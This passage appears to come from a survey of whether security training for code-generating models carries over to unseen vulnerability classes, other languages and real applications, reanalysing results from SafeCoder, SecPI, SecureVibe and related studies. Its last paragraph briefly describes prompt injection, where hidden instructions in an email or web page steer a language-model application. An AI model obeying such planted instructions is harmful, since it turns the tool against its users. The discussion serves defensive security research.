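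## Whether training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of attack

Security training that teaches a model only the defences in its examples doesn't prepare it for other attacks. SecPI and SecureVibe both tested their models on weaknesses held out of the fine-tuning data, and both report that the training carried over. Training with earlier methods mostly had not carried over.

### Defences that stayed with their examples

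The clearest negative result comes from SafeCoder, a 2024 method that trains on matched secure and insecure programs. Jingxuan He and colleagues trained models on 25 CWEs, then tested them on those and on others absent from the training data. The table shows how much of the code CodeQL classified as secure after ordinary fine-tuning and after SafeCoder training.

| Model | CWEs in the training data | CWEs left out |
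|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 62.9%, 92.1% | 61.4%, 57.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 66.6%, 91.2% | 49.3%, 50.4% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 69.9%, 90.9% | 63.3%, 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1%, 89.6% | 57.7%, 67.4% |

The average gain was 25 points on the familiar CWEs and less than 2 on the others, and almost all of that smaller gain came from Mistral. When He and colleagues trained StarCoder only on SVEN's older data, which covers nine CWEs, its overall score fell from 92.1% to 74.1%, and it did badly on the CWEs missing from that data. The models apparently needed examples of each defence, as the sceptics would expect.

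He and Vechev had been more hopeful about SVEN itself. They tested it on 4 and then 13 CWEs outside its training data, and the secure prefix helped in many cases. In others it made no difference, probably because the training data contained nothing relevant, but it never made the code less secure.

Ordinary fine-tuning on secure code can make a model produce more vulnerabilities. In *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), CodeLlama 7B produced 30 vulnerabilities on a CodeQL benchmark before training and 58 after such fine-tuning (another sentence in the paper gives 50). With the paper's own method, a form of self-play, it produced 27. The training data covered 110 CWEs and the benchmark 40, so the two probably overlapped, although the paper presents this as a test on unseen weaknesses.

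### From injection to memory errors

SecPI trains models to look for possible weaknesses before writing code, a procedure that should carry over to unfamiliar attacks more easily than a set of defences would. To test this, the SecPI team sorted CWEs into two groups. The injection group has 27 entries in which a program mishandles untrusted data, from SQL injection to unsafe file paths. The memory group has 15, including buffer and integer overflows but also infinite loops and excessive memory use. The team trained QwQ 32B on problems from only one group and tested it on the other group's CWEval tasks.

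The published results contain an error. The secure share cannot be lower than the secure pass rate, because the functional pass rate cannot exceed 100%. But after injection training, the paper reports a secure pass rate of 73.3% and a secure share of 51.3%, which would require working code on 143% of the tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the two rows of scores were swapped, but the gains printed beside them are in the correct rows. The table shows how this would work.

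| | Injection training, memory tasks | Memory training, injection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure pass rate, as published | 73.3% (+8.9) | 89.3% (+24.8) |
| Secure share, as published | 51.3% (+26.0) | 68.8% (+39.3) |
| Likely secure pass rate, before and after | 42.4%, 51.3% | 44.0%, 68.8% |
| Likely secure share, before and after | 47.3%, 73.3% | 50.0%, 89.3% |
| Implied functional pass rate, before and after | 90%, 70% | 88%, 77% |

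The implied functional pass rates resemble those in SecPI's main experiment, where QwQ 32B's rate fell from about 84% to 71%. If the gains had moved along with the scores, the untrained model would have written working code for only 39% of the memory tasks, which is implausible given its 84% on the whole suite.

In another, smaller discrepancy, the abstract gives the gain on memory tasks as 9.9 points instead of 8.9, and the summary on Wang and colleagues' lab website repeats the higher figure. This may be a typo, since the paper also gives its main result as 62.2% in one table and 63.2% in another.

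Training on either group improved security on the other, by roughly 9 points in one case and 25 in the other, and the direction of this result is fairly reliable. The exact levels won't be reliable until the researchers correct the table, and each test is small because CWEval has only 119 tasks. If the reading above is right, the gain on memory tasks also came with a large drop in the share of tasks with working code, from nine in ten to seven in ten.

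Training on memory problems produced the more surprising result. All the training solutions are in Python, which checks array bounds automatically, so its programs can rarely overflow a buffer. The most common memory weakness in the full training set was excessive memory allocation. A model can hardly learn from such problems how to make a username safe to display in a web page. It more likely learned to go through possible weaknesses, then used defences from its earlier training. SecPI's gain from training on problems with no evident security risk supports this explanation.

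However, the researchers separated the problems by their CWE labels, and the teacher was free to name any CWE while solving them. It may well have considered an overflow while working on an injection problem, just as the trained model checked for one before it reached the cross-site scripting flaw in the greeting function. The student could therefore have read about the held-out weaknesses in the teacher's traces, even though none of its training problems carried their labels.

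### From Python to other languages

SecPI's training data contain only Python, so CWEval's tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript also test whether the habit depends on the language. The table compares the percentage-point gains on those tasks with the gains on the whole suite.

| Model | Secure pass rate, all tasks | Secure pass rate, other languages | Secure share, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
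| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | +7.2 | +5.3 | +19.2 |
| Qwen 14B-D | +7.5 | +6.1 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B-D | +8.4 | +4.5 | +18.5 |

All four models improved outside Python, though three of them improved less there than on the suite as a whole. A company would therefore not have to collect training problems in every language its developers use. The result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because someone who hides a second command in a package name attacks a Go program in much the same way as a Python one, and the defence is similar too.

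### SecureVibe on unseen CWE numbers

Wang and colleagues' *SecureVibe* tests agents on larger tasks, but it counts a weakness as unseen whenever its exact CWE number did not appear in training. By this measure, 78 SusVibes tasks cover 48 unseen CWE numbers, and 140 BaxBench tasks cover three: log injection (CWE-117), resource exhaustion (CWE-400) and unsafe file upload (CWE-434).

The secure pass rate of the version trained with hints rose 11.5 points on the SusVibes tasks, from 7.7% to 19.2%. But its functional pass rate rose 18 points on the same tasks, and an agent that finishes more programs will usually finish more secure ones. Converting the percentages back into task counts lets us separate this effect from any improvement in security itself.

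| Training of Qwen 3.5 35B | SusVibes, secure among working | Secure share | BaxBench, secure among working | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 16 | 38% | 15 of 44 | 34% |
| Four tasks | 10 of 24 | 42% | 19 of 47 | 40% |
| Four tasks, then rewards | 12 of 26 | 46% | 25 of 55 | 45% |
| Four tasks, then rewards and hints | 15 of 30 | 50% | 19 of 56 | 34% |

On SusVibes, the hint-guided agent wrote nine more secure solutions than the untrained one. If the share of working solutions that were secure had stayed at 37.5%, the hint-guided agent's 30 working solutions would have included about 11 secure ones. So roughly five of the nine came from general skill and four from better security. On BaxBench, the same agent wrote 12 more working servers, but about a third of its working servers were secure, as before training, so general skill accounts for the entire gain in secure servers.

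Training with rewards alone did better on BaxBench. The resulting model produced 55 working servers, of which 25 were secure. If the proportion of working servers that were secure had stayed the same as before training, about 19 would have been secure, so about six of the ten additional secure servers reflect better security rather than more working servers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the SusVibes gains were statistically significant by comparing results task by task. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect. The hint-guided agent's p-values were 0.0013 for its functional gain and 0.0117 for its gain in secure pass rate. The reward-trained agent's p-value for its functional gain was 0.0414. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the hint-guided agent's extra secure solutions, but the test doesn't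 show whether they came from security skill or general skill.

The paper reports no such test for the secure share or for BaxBench. A rough calculation that treats the solutions as independent gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the rise from 38% to 50% on SusVibes and about 0.25 for the reward-trained agent's rise on BaxBench. Either rise could easily be due to chance. The comparison also uses a different set of tasks for each agent. At least 14 of the hint-guided agent's 30 working solutions are for tasks that the untrained agent failed, and those tasks may be easier or harder to secure.

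All 140 "unseen" BaxBench tasks also include a familiar weakness. According to the paper's breakdown, every BaxBench task involves handling errors and exceptions, and so does every AutoBaxBench task used in training. A server has to pass all its security tests to count as secure, and error handling was one of the areas in which training with rewards alone helped more than training with hints added. Some of the reward-trained agent's progress on these tasks may therefore be unrelated to the three new weaknesses. The SusVibes tasks are a cleaner test, since only 7 of the 78 are also labelled with a familiar weakness.

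### How unfamiliar an unseen weakness is

Weaknesses that are numbered separately can still call for similar defences. For instance, the hint-guided agent probably improved on unsafe file uploads partly because it had detailed hints about file paths, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Whether the weakness is in how a program handles uploads or paths, an attacker tries to get a file into a place or form that the program should have refused. The improvement is real and useful, but an agent could make it without learning to think about attackers in general.

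Such overlaps are common in the CWE list. Patir and colleagues point out that a single principle, such as input validation, covers many CWEs, while one CWE may call for several principles. SecPI's grouping is stricter than SecureVibe's but has the same problem, since it puts "Improper Input Validation" in the injection group and "Improper Validation of Array Index" in the memory group.

Systems that look up security advice benefit from overlaps between weaknesses. *RESCUE* (2025), which retrieves guidelines and adds them to the prompt, improved results by an average of 3.9 points on CWEs missing from its collection, and by more on those it contained. The paper attributes the gains on missing CWEs to similarities among buffer overflow variants and to the many guidelines that apply to several weaknesses. SEEK also draws on related entries, and Gadey and colleagues report that on 9 of the 13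 CWEs without a stored repair, every solution worked and was secure. Neither system retrains the coding model, so a good score on unseen CWEs may come from the retrieved material rather than from anything the model has learned.

Resource exhaustion is a better test of transfer than file upload. In SecureVibe's breakdown, neither training set has any resource exhaustion tasks, while BaxBench has 112, most of the 140. The defence is also different, because the program has to limit how much work or memory a visitor can demand, and even a well-formed request can require too much.

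Even so, the model's pretraining data almost certainly covered resource exhaustion, which Patir and colleagues call a familiar class of weakness. They tested four systems on 6,382 questions about what published secure-coding rules require, why they matter, and how and when to apply them. Every system averaged at least 86.2% on each of the three rule collections. Security training made little difference to these scores. A Qwen2.5 14B model trained with SafeCoder scored within one point of the version without that training.

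The held-out tests measure whether training on some weaknesses makes a model use what it already knows about others. This is worth measuring because most real attacks are of known kinds, and it is close to what supporters of training claim.

Before this training, models also handle some weaknesses much better than others. In *BaxBench*'s results for the older Qwen2.5 72B on plain prompts, log injection was present in every working server that could have had it, resource exhaustion in 48%, and unsafe file upload in none. An average over "unseen" weaknesses therefore depends heavily on which ones are missing from the training data, because a model may have much more room to improve on some than on others.

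### Threats that no list spells out

Broader test suites reduce that dependence but still start from the list. Wu and colleagues' *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, from October 2026, has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities and covers 24 CWEs, including 21 of the 25 that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2025. The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. Security tests can only run known attacks, so no suite of this kind can show how a model would handle an attack that nobody has yet described.

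Many known threats also depend on rules specific to one application. A business-logic flaw lets people use a program's ordinary functions in a way its owner never intended, for instance by redeeming the same voucher twice. The code may contain no dangerous call, and whether it is wrong depends on what the owner meant to allow. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) is a benchmark for finding such flaws in existing software. No published study appears to test whether security training helps a model avoid writing them.

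Studies of whole applications suggest that coding agents have more trouble with weaknesses that have no standard defence. SecurityWeek describes a test in which the security company Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications. Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 results, but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting, two weaknesses with well-established defences. The agents did worse where no general rule exists, as in authorisation, which determines what each user may do. Fifteen applications are a small sample, but the pattern is plausible. A model needs to know a business's rules to decide who may cancel an order, but not to write a safe database query.

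Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 publicly accessible web applications that people had built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. AI agents searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers checked each candidate, confirming 1,186 vulnerabilities. At least one was found in 91% of the applications. Broken access control was the most common type, accounting for 29% of the flaws and affecting 64% of the applications. Injection was second at 17%, so well-known weaknesses still occur in real projects.

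Deng and colleagues attribute 63.4% of the vulnerabilities to "knowledge defects", in which the user and the agent fail to recognise what security the application needs. They inferred the causes from the code, its history and its comments, so the percentage depends on their judgement. But it fits the idea that agents often miss how a familiar kind of attack applies to a particular program. Holding one CWE number out of the training data does not test whether agents can recognise this, because an agent could have seen a thousand examples of missing authorisation and still not know that receptionists at one clinic may see appointments but not diagnoses.

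Other flaws occurred when the agent wrote a protection but did not apply it everywhere. In one application, it added an access key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open. The agent could evidently recognise the threat and defend against it. Deng and colleagues traced 9.3% of the vulnerabilities to changes of this kind, and a test on a single new function would never reveal them.

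Prompt injection would be a good test of whether training carries over, because the threat is fairly new. Developers now ask models to build applications that contain a language model, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that such an application reads. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) notes that OWASP's 2025 list of risks for these applications ranks prompt injection first, but the study covers attacks on the coding tools themselves. Apparently no one has tested whether a model trained with SecPI or SecureVibe would protect an email assistant it was asked to build from prompt injection.
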